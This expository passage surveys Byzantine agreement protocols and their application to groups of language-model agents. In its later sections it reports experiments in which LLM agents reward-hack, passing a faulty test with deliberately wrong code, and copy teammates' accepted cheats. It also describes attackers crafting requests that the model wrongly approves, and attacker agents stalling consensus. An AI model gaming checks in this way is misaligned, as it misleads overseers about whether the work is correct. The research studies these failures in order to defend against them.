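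A committee member reveals itself only when it sends its message with proof of its selection. The adversary can corrupt the member at that moment, but Chen and Micali assume that the adversary cannot recall the message. Agreement takes several steps, so a new committee selects itself for each step, and its members need no private information from the previous committee. The adversary therefore identifies each member only after that member has finished its work.

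A corrupted member could still sign a second, conflicting message for the step it has just completed. To prevent this, honest users sign each message with a single-use key and destroy the key afterwards.

An adversary could also gain seats by manipulating the seed or opening many accounts. Chen and Micali warn that if the seed depended directly on the last block, an adversary with a thousandth of the money could try out different payments until it controlled every leader. They therefore maintain a separate seed that the adversary cannot steer. *Dandelion* (2021) explains that Algorand prevents the second attack by weighting a user's chance of selection by account balance.

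Self-selection also makes the committee's size random. If each of 1,000 agents selects itself with a 2% chance, the average committee has 20 members, and a rule that requires two thirds of that average needs 14 votes. With 900 honest agents, fewer than 14 select themselves in about one draw in seven, and the step then stalls unless Byzantine members vote too. Algorand has about 1,500 users work on each block and is designed to keep the chance that users end up with conflicting histories to at most one in a trillion.

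The weakest assumption is that users destroy their keys. *Another Look at ALGORAND* (2019) objects that users have no incentive to do so and could sell their keys to an attacker later. *A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries* (Dryja, Liu and Narula, 2020) adds that secure erasure is hard to guarantee in practice even when users want it.

Abraham, Chan and colleagues avoid erasure by drawing separate committees for "yes" and "no". An agent eligible to vote "yes" is no more likely than any other to be eligible to vote "no", so corrupting it after its vote gives the adversary no special advantage. In the group of 1,000, each of the 900 honest agents tries for one committee and each of the 100 Byzantine agents tries for both. These 1,100 attempts yield 22 votes on average, while accepting both values would take 28. The margin is thin with a committee this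 small, but the risk of accepting both values falls exponentially as the committee grows.

This works for yes/no decisions, but when agents choose among many possible proposals, an attacker can keep inventing proposals until it finds one on which enough of its own agents are eligible to vote. Dryja and colleagues call this vote grinding. In their protocol, eligibility does not depend on the proposal, and an agent must complete a slow computation before each vote, so a corrupted member cannot produce a second vote in time.

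They also prove two limits on protocols in which honest agents send every message to everyone and only a few agents speak. Such protocols cannot completely rule out disagreement, even against a static adversary. These protocols also fail against an adaptive adversary on a network that is asynchronous until some unknown moment, because the adversary can hold back messages and force repeated elections until chance produces a series of committees that it dominates. Abraham, Chan and colleagues do have a protocol for partial synchrony, but they assume an unknown delay limit that holds from the start.

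### If the adversary can delete messages

Secret self-selection fails against a strongly adaptive adversary, which can delete a message after seeing who sent it. In the group of 1,000, the adversary could wait for all 20 committee members to speak, corrupt them and delete their messages. With 100 corruptions, it could do this to five committees in a row.

Abraham, Chan and colleagues proved that any protocol that succeeds with probability ¾ + ε against such an adversary must send at least (εf)² messages on average, even if it uses signatures, verifiable random functions or proof of work.

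The proof extends one that Dolev and Reischuk gave for deterministic protocols in 1985. Suppose an honest sender broadcasts "no", and let V be a set of f/2 other agents. In one run, the adversary corrupts all of V, whose members follow the protocol except that they send each other nothing and each ignores the first f/2 messages it receives. The honest agents outside V must decide "no". If V receives at most (f/2)² messages in total, some member p receives at most f/2 and so ignores everything sent to it.

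In a second run, the adversary leaves p honest and corrupts the agents, at most f/2 of them, that would have written to p, making them withhold those messages. The remaining agents outside V notice no difference and decide "no" again. But p has heard nothing and must use a default. If the default is "yes", two honest agents disagree. If it is "no", the adversary can use the same attack when the sender broadcasts "yes".

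In a deterministic protocol, the adversary can calculate beforehand which agents will send messages to a given agent p. Self-selection uses random choices to hide the senders' identities in advance, which lets it work with fewer messages. A strongly adaptive adversary can pick p at random and, without predicting the senders, wait for each message to p, corrupt its sender and delete the message. The only defence is for honest agents to hear from more senders than the adversary can corrupt.

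### Catching agents that bias the coin

On an asynchronous network without cryptography, agents can try to identify those that keep spoiling the coin. King and Saia introduced this approach, and Huang, Pettie and Zhu compare it to forensic accounting. In their protocols, agents broadcast messages in a way that prevents anyone from sending different versions to different agents, and they ignore any message that does not follow from earlier ones. A Byzantine agent can still choose its coin tosses instead of making them at random, but if it does this often enough, the tosses no longer look random.

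Their first protocol works for f < n/4. Each agent contributes m tosses to every coin. Since the adversary can delay up to f honest agents, as few as n − 2f of them may take part, in which case the average square of their total is m(n − 2f). About half the time, this total favors the outcome the adversary doesn't want, and the Byzantine agents have to cancel it. The average square of the Byzantine agents' total must therefore be at least ½m(n − 2f), whereas f agents tossing fairly would produce mf. The first figure is larger when n > 4f. The excess eventually appears either as one agent with unusually large totals or as two agents whose totals are positively correlated.

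When f is n/4 or more, the Byzantine agents can evade these tests. They cancel the honest total when it goes against the outcome they want and copy it when it favors that outcome, so on average their tosses look unrelated to anyone else's. *Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience via Statistical Fraud Detection* (Huang, Pettie and Zhu, 2022) redesigned the coin to prevent this and reached the limit of f < n/3.

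In the new design, agents that already know the marked value bias the coin towards it. If more than f agents do this, their bias determines the result and the run ends. If f or fewer do, the run still ends whenever all agents read the same result. The adversary can prolong the run only by making agents read different results, so it must cancel the honest tosses every time and can never copy them.

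The smallest case, with n = 4 and f = 1, shows how this exposes a Byzantine agent. One honest agent is slow, so two honest agents and one Byzantine agent toss. We measure each agent's total in units of its typical size. To keep the sum near zero, the Byzantine agent must contribute roughly the negative of the other two agents' sum. Suppose we multiply two agents' totals for each coin and add up the products over 100 coins. The result is usually within about 10 of zero for the two honest agents, but around −100 for the Byzantine agent and either honest one.

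The test reveals a suspicious pair but not which of the two is Byzantine, so the protocol lowers the weight of both by the same amount. In the example, the Byzantine agent belongs to two suspicious pairs, so each honest agent has lost only half its weight by the time the Byzantine agent has lost all of its own. In general, honest agents lose no more weight in total than Byzantine ones, apart from a small error, so they keep their slim majority among the agents that take part. With high probability, the Byzantine agents run out of weight after at most 3f rounds of reductions, and agreement follows.

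A sleeper attack achieves little here, because the coin still works while Byzantine agents toss fairly to protect their weight. The test depends on knowing exactly how an honest agent's tosses should be distributed. There is no such benchmark for agents that answer questions, because honest ones may make the same mistakes.

The protocol is also too slow for a working system. Its running time grows at a rate between n⁴ and n¹², depending on how close f is to n/3. For 100 agents, that is between 10⁸ and 10²⁴ message delays, before constant and logarithmic factors. The protocol does show that agreement in polynomial time is possible under these conditions.

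### What each choice costs

| Method | Suitable conditions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic protocol | Small group, synchronous network | f + 1 rounds in the worst case |
| Coin tossed by rotating committees | Large group, synchronous network, no reliance on secrets | Many rounds if f is large, and about n² messages in each |
| Coin from secret shares | Any network, adversary cannot break cryptography | Trusted dealer, messages of order n² |
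| Secretly self-selected committees | Very large group, synchronous network, adversary cannot delete sent messages | Key erasure or a substitute for it, and a small risk of disagreement |
| Statistical fraud detection | Asynchronous network, no cryptography | Running time of n⁴ or more |

For a small group on a synchronous network, the deterministic protocol is the best choice. Seven agents need three rounds of 42 messages each, and random choices would save little. If the network has no reliable limit on message delay, the coin from secret shares is the practical option, provided the agents can agree on who will set it up.

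Secret committees are worth their extra assumptions only when the group is large. In the group of 1,000, letting 20 agents speak reduces the traffic per step from about a million messages to 20,000. A group of 30 would save very little and would risk drawing a committee with too many corrupted agents. Secret committees are also unsuitable if an attacker may control the agents' routers and delete messages.

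The savings also depend on an honest majority. *Communication Lower Bounds for Cryptographic Broadcast Protocols* (Blum, Boyle and colleagues, 2023) shows that when n/2 + k agents may be corrupt, an adaptive adversary can force any agent it chooses to send messages to more than k others, even if it cannot delete messages. If 51% may be corrupt, that means more than 1% of the group, whatever its size.

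A publicly drawn committee can still be adequate if corruption takes time. If an attacker needs hours to break into a machine and the committee finishes in seconds, only corruptions in place before the draw matter, and the 0.2% figure applies again. For this to hold, the draw must be unpredictable, members must lose their authority as soon as they finish, and no single flaw can give the attacker all 20 machines at once.

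## Planning for faults that move, spread or share a cause

The thresholds in the previous sections assume that at most f agents turn Byzantine during a run. That assumption is hard to defend for a system that runs for months. An attacker driven out of one machine may enter another, agents may pick up bad behaviour from each other, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

### When the adversary moves on

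A mobile adversary controls at most f agents at any moment, but it can release some and take over others. The number of agents a group needs depends on what an agent does after it is released. The usual models assume a copy of the code that the adversary cannot alter, so a released agent runs the correct program again, but its memory may still contain values the adversary planted.

Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, compared four models, each known by the name of an author who introduced it. In three of them, the adversary moves between rounds:

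- In Garay's model, a released agent knows it was corrupted. It stays silent for one round and rebuilds its value from what the others send.
- In Bonnet's model, it does not know, and it sends its planted value to everyone.
- In Sasaki's model, it does not know either, and the adversary has also left a queue of outgoing messages, which may differ from one recipient to the next.

In Buhrman's model, the adversary can move between agents only with messages, so an agent it has left is never due to send while its memory is still corrupted.

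In approximate agreement, each agent starts with a number, and the honest agents must end up within a small chosen distance of each other, inside the range of the honest starting numbers. If the same agents stay faulty throughout, the averaging methods that Bonomi and colleagues study need the number of agents, n, to exceed 3a + 2s + b, where a agents may equivocate, s agents send the same wrong value to everyone, and b agents are visibly silent. If the adversary can move between agents, the f agents it controls add 3f to this bound in every model. The f agents it has just released add nothing in Buhrman's model, f in Garay's, 2f in Bonnet's and 3f in Sasaki's.

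Suppose f = 2, and the adversary holds agents 1 and 2 in one round and agents 3 and 4 in the next.

| Model | What agents 1 and 2 send after their release | Requirement | Smallest group for f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhrman | Correct messages | n > 3f | 7 |
| Garay | Nothing for one round | n > 4f | 9 |
| Bonnet | One planted value, the same for everyone | n > 5f | 11 |
| Sasaki | Planted values that may differ by recipient | n > 6f | 13 |

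No method can work with fewer agents. For example, suppose that of eight agents in Garay's model, the adversary controls two, two are silent and four are honest. Two of the honest agents hold 0 and the other two hold 1. The adversary's agents send 0 to the first pair and 1 to the second. Each agent in the first pair sees four zeros and two ones. It would see the same if the two agents reporting 1 were the adversary's and every honest agent held 0, and then it would have to choose 0. By the same reasoning, the second pair has to choose 1, so the two pairs' values never get any closer.

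Bonomi and colleagues prove that, with enough agents, an agent has a sound value again by the end of the first round after the adversary leaves it. At most f agents therefore start any round with planted values, even after the adversary has visited the whole group. For exact agreement, they report the same four thresholds, taken from earlier papers, although Garay's own algorithm needed n > 6f and Banu and colleagues later lowered this to n > 4f.

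Other tasks have different thresholds. *Tight Mobile Byzantine Tolerant Atomic Storage* (2015) proves that agents cannot maintain a shared storage register with n ≤ 3f in Garay's model, or with n ≤ 4f in Bonnet's and Sasaki's. For f = 2, that means at least seven agents in Garay's model and nine in the other two. Broadcast can require more agents. *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults* (2023) finds that one form of it requires n > 5f on a synchronous network. In the proof, f agents lie while another f fall silent. Tolerating f lying agents and k silent ones requires n > 3f + 2k, which becomes n > 5f when k = f.

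### Restarting agents on a schedule

These thresholds are useful only if something keeps the number of corrupt agents at f or below. One way is to restart every agent periodically from a clean copy, whether or not it looks corrupt. A restarted agent also knows it has restarted, so it can stay silent until it has rebuilt its state, as in Garay's model. If agents restart one at a time, only one is silent at any moment. For f = 2, the formula for approximate agreement then gives n > 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, so eight agents are enough instead of nine.

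Suppose a restart takes 15 minutes and the eight agents take turns without a pause. Each agent then restarts every two hours and runs for 105 minutes between restarts. If the attacker corrupts an agent as soon as it comes back, that agent stays corrupt for those 105 minutes. To hold three agents at once, the attacker must corrupt two more in that time. If it works on one agent at a time and needs at least 52.5 minutes for each, it cannot corrupt the third before the first goes down for its restart.

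In general, f times the break-in time must be at least as long as the time an agent runs between restarts. An attacker that needs only 40 minutes would hold three agents from minute 80 to minute 105. To prevent this, the operator would have to cut each restart to about 11 minutes.

The calculation fails if the attacker can prepare several break-ins and launch them together. It also fails if the clean copy still contains the flaw that let the attacker in, because the second break-in may take seconds. The operator therefore has to repair or vary the software between restarts. The operator also has to give each agent a new signing key, in case the attacker has copied the old one.

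The protocol must also tolerate faults that are limited per window rather than over the whole run. Lewko and Lewko observe that the original correctness proofs for Ben-Or's and Bracha's protocols depend only on how many agents are faulty at one time. They show that a variant of these protocols still works against an adversary that resets a limited number of agents in every window of the run. But on an asynchronous network, if that number is a fixed share of the group, any protocol that never errs and finishes with probability one must take exponentially long.

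### Filtering values from moving attackers

*Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (Wang, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that use a trimming filter to discard the extreme values they receive, then average the rest. The attackers are weaker than Byzantine ones because they broadcast, as radio sensors do, so they send every neighbour the same value. This restriction makes Bonnet's and Sasaki's models identical. If every agent can hear every other, the filters need at least 2f + 1 agents in Buhrman's model, 3f + 1 in Garay's and 4f + 1 in Bonnet's. For f = 2, that is five, seven and nine agents.

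The ordinary filter always keeps the agent's own value, which is a mistake if the adversary has just set that value. Wang and colleagues let a newly released agent discard its own value too. For Bonnet's model, they also double the number of values discarded at each end, because the f released agents may send wrong values in addition to those from the f attackers.

They simulated ten networks, each with 100 agents placed at random in a 100-metre square, and set the filters for five attackers. With a radio range of 70 metres, agents using the ordinary filter reached agreement in all ten networks despite five stationary attackers, but a single mobile attacker was enough to defeat this filter. The filter for Bonnet's model withstood five attackers in every mobile model. At a range of 50 metres, however, it failed in all ten networks because it discards 20 values each time and the agents had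 too few neighbours.

The simulated attackers moved at random and sent only negative numbers, while honest agents started with values between 0 and 100. The ordinary filter failed even against this crude attack, which is strong evidence against using it here. The new filters' success in simulation is weaker evidence that they would withstand a cleverer attacker, but proofs cover that case for networks in which every agent hears every other.

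Robinson and colleagues use a similar precaution against an adversary that blocks a different set of agents in each round. An agent that was blocked, or that has received too few values, erases its own value and stays undecided until it hears from enough peers. Otherwise the adversary could bias the result by releasing agents that still hold old values.

The number of corrupt agents may also grow. *Resilient Consensus for Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Spreading Processes* (Wang, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) treats corruption as an epidemic from which agents eventually recover. In its numerical example, each infected agent initially infects about four others, and infections peak at more than 40% of the group, above the one-third limit for agreement without signatures. The peak stays just below 30% if agents reduce their contacts by 30% throughout, and below 25% if they reduce contacts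 in proportion to the current infection level.

Agents reduce contacts by ignoring more of the values they receive, so the amount they filter rises and falls with the infection level. The scheme relies on local authorities to estimate that level and announce it in real time. Their estimate would miss corrupt agents that behave honestly until they attack.

### Honest agents that copy a cheat

Language models can become infected merely by reading an infected agent's value, which does not happen in the epidemic model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments involved 20,111 agents and mostly used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

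Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected" according to whether it passed the visible tests.

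Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. For most models, one accepted cheat was enough to make cheating much more common. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 44% cheated when the record held no cheat and 96% when it held one. For gpt-4.1 the figures were 9% and 86%, and for gpt-5.6-terra they were 17% and 58%.

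Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record also cheated.

When the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no bad example to follow. A team of four can withstand one Byzantine agent, but if each member independently has a 33% chance of cheating, two or more will cheat about 39% of the time, even without an attacker.

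Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating spreads. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the remaining 191 were free to choose whether to cheat. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of the free agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

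These percentages correspond to about 21 agents and then 57. A group of 256 can reach agreement with up to 85 Byzantine agents, so four rounds of copying did not exceed the theoretical limit. But an operator who had allowed for only 20 bad agents, because breaking into even one is hard, would have set the limit too low for even the first round. A fixed f has to include both the agents an attacker can break into and the honest agents that a corrupt one can win over. How many it can win over depends on the model, the instructions and which agents see each other's work.

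An agent that cheats on a programming problem may still count and relay votes correctly, so the cheaters did not necessarily threaten agreement. But they can skew a vote on which code is right, because they tend to support the same wrong answer.

Warnings worked best when they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests.

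A simpler precaution for a vote is to collect each agent's answer before showing that agent the others' answers. In teams of 256 with an empty record and no mention of acceptance, two of 159 agents cheated.

Restarting agents may also help if it clears what they have read. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% if the predecessor had seen the cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. But a fresh agent will still see the cheat if it opens a shared record that contains it.

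The results come from one kind of task, with a test that no honest solution could pass. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the 256-agent networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. With 84 trials, a true cheating rate of up to about 4% remains possible. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A group's resistance to copying therefore has to be measured on the task it will perform.

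### When every copy makes the same mistake

Agents can also fail together without influencing each other. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) considers agents that vote on whether to approve an action, such as giving a program write access to a company's servers. Every honest agent receives the same evidence, signs one vote and sends it on time. If the agents share a model, a prompt or a source of information, they may all approve an action that breaks the rules, even though the protocol has worked as designed.

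Adding copies of a model does not solve this. If every copy wrongly approves a certain kind of case, and the copies have enough votes to decide, the group will be wrong at least as often as such cases occur, however many copies it has.

If seven copies all fail together on 5% of questions and otherwise err independently 10% of the time, each is wrong 14.5% of the time. If all these errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on about 1% of questions. Because some are shared, it is wrong on about 5.3%, and adding more copies cannot bring this below 5%.

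He and Yu add two numbers to the fault bound. The first, e, is the largest number of honest agents expected to approve the same bad proposal. The second, u, is the largest number of honest agents whose support for a good proposal is missing, because they reject it, abstain or answer too late. Both are estimates that hold with a stated probability, such as 95%. If a proposal needs q approvals out of n, three conditions apply:

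- q > f + e, so that a bad proposal cannot pass.
- q > (n + f)/2, so that two conflicting proposals cannot both pass.
- q ≤ n − f − u, so that a good proposal can still pass.

The second condition does not contain e, because a mistaken honest agent still signs only one of two conflicting proposals. Shared errors therefore threaten the quality of the decision but not agreement on it. If e and u are both zero, the conditions reduce to the classical n > 3f.

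He and Yu illustrate this with seven agents and f = 1. For seven copies of one model, they assume e = 5 and u = 2. Blocking bad proposals then takes seven approvals, but only four are certain to be available for a good one, so no threshold works. For a group drawn from three model families, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, and a threshold of exactly five satisfies all the conditions. If one question can mislead all the honest copies of a model, e equals n − f, and blocking bad proposals takes more approvals than there are agents, whatever the size of the group.

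The numbers in the example are invented, and the paper reports no experiments. Its proofs show what follows from a given e, but not how large e is for real models. Different designs do not guarantee independent errors. The paper cites older work by Knight and Leveson, who found that separately written versions of a program could fail on the same inputs. Models from different companies may likewise share training data or tools. Mixing them, or capping the combined weight of agents built on one model, helps only if it measurably lowers the number of agents that fail together.

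That number is hard to measure because the dangerous cases are rare. If a group passes 500 test cases without a joint failure, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. He and Yu suggest repeating the tests about every 30 days and immediately after any model change.

An average over typical cases is also a poor guide to what happens when an attacker can choose the request. If the attacker has access to the same model as the agents, it can search in private for a request that the model wrongly approves, then submit that request to the group. The group can then approve the request even when f is zero, because the attacker doesn't need to corrupt any agents.

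## Trimming outlying proposals

The thresholds so far assume that honest agents carry out a protocol correctly. Many groups of language models have no protocol beyond a prompt that asks them to agree, and how often they do depends on the model, the group's size and the prompt's wording.

### Agents with only a prompt

Berdoz and colleagues asked groups of Qwen3 models to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, it read a summary of the previous round, sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, and voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two thirds of all agents, attackers included, voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agreement was valid only if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

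With no attackers, 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Across both models, it fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 to 33.3% in groups of 16.

Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs when the prompt warned that malicious agents might be present, and in 75.4% when it did not. The second prompt also told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust each other, so some of the difference may come from that reassurance.

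Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even a single attacker made the rate of valid agreement collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and runs rarely ended with an invalid result.

The design partly explains this. The attackers' prompt counted a missed deadline as a win, so they had no reason to push for a particular number. They could also vote against stopping, and if three or four did, the run could end only if all eight honest agents voted to stop. One line of the honest agents' instructions also said that all agents had to propose the same value to win, which an attacker can always prevent.

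The attackers could read the history and keep private notes, so they could change tactics during a run. But they all worked from the same prompt, and each had to send the same message to everyone. The experiment shows that even these restricted attackers can block agreement. It does not show what attackers could do if they sent different messages to different agents or wanted a specific outcome.

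Newer models do better, at least without attackers. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network and offered them a payoff for agreeing on one of two colours. Half would earn slightly more from red and half from blue. Six open models agreed in 7.6% of 2,160 games, while ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 71% of 180. But ChatGPT agents never agreed when the network consisted of nine tight clusters of four and they could see their neighbours' colours but not send messages.

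Whether agents reach agreement also depends on group size. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), one agent at a time saw everyone's choice between two meaningless options and chose again. Most models drifted towards the more popular option, but only up to a certain group size. ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* puts the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

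One obstacle is that agents keep changing their proposals. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compared people and language models in a guessing game where players received feedback only on the group as a whole. Some people kept the same guess for an entire game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model did this, and the models kept changing their guesses even when the group was close to its target.

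### The filter, step by step

A trimming filter replaces the agents' judgement with arithmetic. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, used one to reach approximate agreement within the range of the honest starting values. On a synchronous network with n ≥ 3f + 1, each honest agent does the following in every round:

1. It sends its current value to all agents, including itself.
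2. It collects n values and fills in a default for any agent that did not send exactly one proper value.
3. It discards the f lowest and the f highest values.
4. It averages values from the remainder and adopts the result.

At most f of the values an agent receives come from Byzantine agents. If a Byzantine value is higher than every honest value, it must be among the f highest, which the agent discards. The agent also discards the f lowest, which removes any Byzantine value below every honest value. Any Byzantine value that remains lies between two honest values, so it cannot move the average outside the honest range.

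Suppose seven agents use the filter with f = 2. The five honest agents hold 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24, and the other two are Byzantine. Each honest agent discards the two lowest and two highest values and averages the remaining three.

| Byzantine agents send | Values that remain | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 50 | 20, 21, 22 | 21 |
| 18 and 18 | 18, 20, 21 | 19.67 |
| 24 and 24 | 21, 22, 24 | 22.33 |
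| 0 and 0 | 18, 20, 21 | 19.67 |
| 50 and 50 | 21, 22, 24 | 22.33 |

If the Byzantine agents send 0 and 50 to everyone, all five honest agents adopt 21 and agree after one round. To prevent this agreement, the Byzantine agents have to equivocate, for instance by sending 18 twice to one honest agent and 24 twice to another. Those two agents then adopt 19.67 and 22.33, so the spread still shrinks from 6 to 2.67, and no other messages could have left it wider. Values inside the honest range do no more damage here than extreme ones, because sending two zeros has the same effect as sending 18 twice.

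Equivocation therefore delays agreement but does not prevent it. The Byzantine agents can still influence the result. They can bring the whole group to 19.67 by sending 18 twice to everyone, or to 22.33 by sending 24 twice. This influence matters more when the honest agents start further apart. If their values run from 5 to 45, a guarantee that the result will lie in that range is of little use.

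### How fast the values converge

Averaging all the values left after trimming is not quite the best choice. If the honest values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, equivocation can leave one agent at 0 and another at 0.67, so the spread shrinks by only a third. Dolev and colleagues average only the lowest remaining value and every f-th value after it. With three values left and f = 2, these are the first and the third. The spread then shrinks by at least half in every round, so a spread of 6 falls to no more than 3.

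In general, the range of honest values shrinks by a factor of at least ⌊(n − 2f − 1)/f⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. With f = 2, the factor is 2 for seven agents and 9 for 22 agents. Dolev and colleagues proved that no averaging rule that always stays in the honest range can guarantee a larger reduction in a single round.

Extreme values can still cause unnecessary rounds. Each agent uses the range of the values it receives in the first round, before trimming, to decide how many rounds to run. If the honest agents' values span 6, three rounds are enough to bring them within 1 of each other. But if the Byzantine agents send 0 and 50, the range appears to be 50, and the agents plan six rounds. Dolev and colleagues limit this delay by letting an agent stop early once f + 1 others have announced that they have stopped, since at least one of those is honest.

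The method also works on an asynchronous network, where no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement. An agent cannot wait for more than n − f values, so two honest agents may average values from different peers. The algorithm by Dolev and colleagues therefore requires n ≥ 5f + 1, or at least 11 agents for f = 2.

All these guarantees depend on setting f high enough. Suppose the seven agents set f = 1 but two of them are Byzantine. If both send 50, each honest agent discards 18 and one of the 50s, then averages 20, 21, 22, 24 and 50 to get 27.4, which is above every honest value. If the Byzantine agents keep sending 50, the honest agents move to 31.9 in the next round and continue climbing towards 50.

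### When agents hear only their neighbours

In many networks, an agent receives values from only some of the others. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues adapted the filter to this case in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. An agent discards the f highest of its neighbours' values that are above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It does the same with the f lowest of those below its own. It then takes a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones, giving each at least a fixed minimum weight.

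The agent always keeps its own value, even when it is one of the extremes. In the seven-agent example where the attackers send 0 and 50, the agent holding 18 discards 0, 24 and 50. With equal weights, it moves to the average of 18, 20, 21 and 22, which is 20.25. The agent holding 24 moves to 21.75, and the other three move to 21.

Whether trimming works depends on how the network is connected, and having many links is not enough. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent hears the three others in its own group and two agents in the other group. Suppose the first group all hold 10, the second all hold 20, and f = 2. Each agent then discards the two values from the other group as outliers, so no agent ever changes its value. The agents fail to agree even though none of them is Byzantine and an attacker would have to remove five agents to cut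 the network in two.

A property called r-robustness prevents this. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one of the groups contains an agent that hears from at least r agents outside its own group. The two groups of four fail this test for r = 3, because no agent hears from more than two outsiders.

Suppose the honest agents with the highest values form one group and those with the lowest form another. If an agent in the high group receives f + 1 lower values from outside the group, it can discard at most f of them, so at least one remains and lowers the agent's own value. An agent in the low group moves up in the same way. The range of honest values shrinks as long as agents in at least one group keep moving this way.

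How robust the network must be depends on the attackers:

- If at most f agents in the whole network equivocate, the honest agents must form an (f + 1)-robust network among themselves. They always do if the whole network is (2f + 1)-robust.
- If attackers must send all their neighbours the same value, their total number may exceed f. It is enough that no honest agent has more than f of them as neighbours and that the network is (2f + 1)-robust.

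The first condition fits the classical bound. In the seven-agent network, the five honest agents all hear each other. The smaller of any two non-overlapping groups of honest agents has at most two members, so each member hears at least three honest agents outside the group. The honest agents therefore form a 3-robust network, as f = 2 requires.

LeBlanc and colleagues found the exact requirement for consensus when there are at most f attackers in total and each sends everyone the same value. For any two groups of agents, at least f + 1 agents across both groups must each receive values from at least f + 1 agents outside their own group, unless every member of one of the groups does. A single such agent is not enough because it may be an attacker. In one of their networks, only two agents in a pair of groups hear from enough outsiders, and if both are attackers that never change their values,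 the groups never agree.

*Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that checking this property in a given network is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for all large networks. It is easier to build robustness in from the start. A small r-robust network stays r-robust as agents are added one at a time, provided each new agent is linked to at least r existing ones. LeBlanc and colleagues showed that agents can still reach agreement when the links change over time, as long as the network is robust enough at regular intervals. In a simulation where this held at one step in every ten, the agents still agreed but took longer.

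LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents, including one attacker with more links than any other agent. With plain averaging, the attacker drove the honest agents out of their initial range and prevented agreement. The filter prevented both. They warn, however, that such an attacker may still draw the group to a value of its choice within the honest agents' range by starting at that value and never changing it.

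### When a language model makes the update

The proofs rely on the final averaging step as much as on the trimming. Trimming ensures that the remaining values lie in the honest range, and averaging ensures that the new value does too. The minimum weights in the average then bring the agents' values closer together. A language model that reads the remaining values in a prompt does not necessarily average them. Given 20, 21 and 22, it may answer 21, repeat its old value of 18 or propose 35, and the proofs do not rule out any of these answers.

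Ordinary code can restore part of the guarantee by forcing the model's answer into the range of the remaining values. The result then stays in the honest range, but the agents may never agree. In the example with 0 and 50, the agents at 18 and 24 would have to move to 20 and 22, so the honest agents would hold 20, 20, 21, 22 and 22. The next trimming again leaves 20, 21 and 22, so every agent can keep its number forever. If code also computes the average, the full proof applies, and the model contributes only its starting value.

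Anand and Pappas asked 15 honest agents, all copies of the small model Llama-3.2-3B, to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent saw only its own value and the proposals from the previous round. In the filtered version, code removed the f lowest and f highest proposals, and the model read the rest before choosing its next proposal.

With prompts alone, two attackers reduced the rate of successful agreement to between 0% and 80%, depending on the length of the run and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. With six or nine attackers, the rate never exceeded 10%, and extending the runs from 10 to 30 rounds did not help. The filter raised the rate to nearly 100%.

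Even with no attackers, the agents agreed in all ten trials with the filter set to f = 6, compared with six out of ten without it. Trimming removed 12 proposals and left each agent with only two or three from the middle of the range, which probably made it easier for the models to settle on the same number.

Anand and Pappas tested values of f that were too high, but none that were too low. Setting f too low was the mistake that let two attackers pull the seven agents towards 50.

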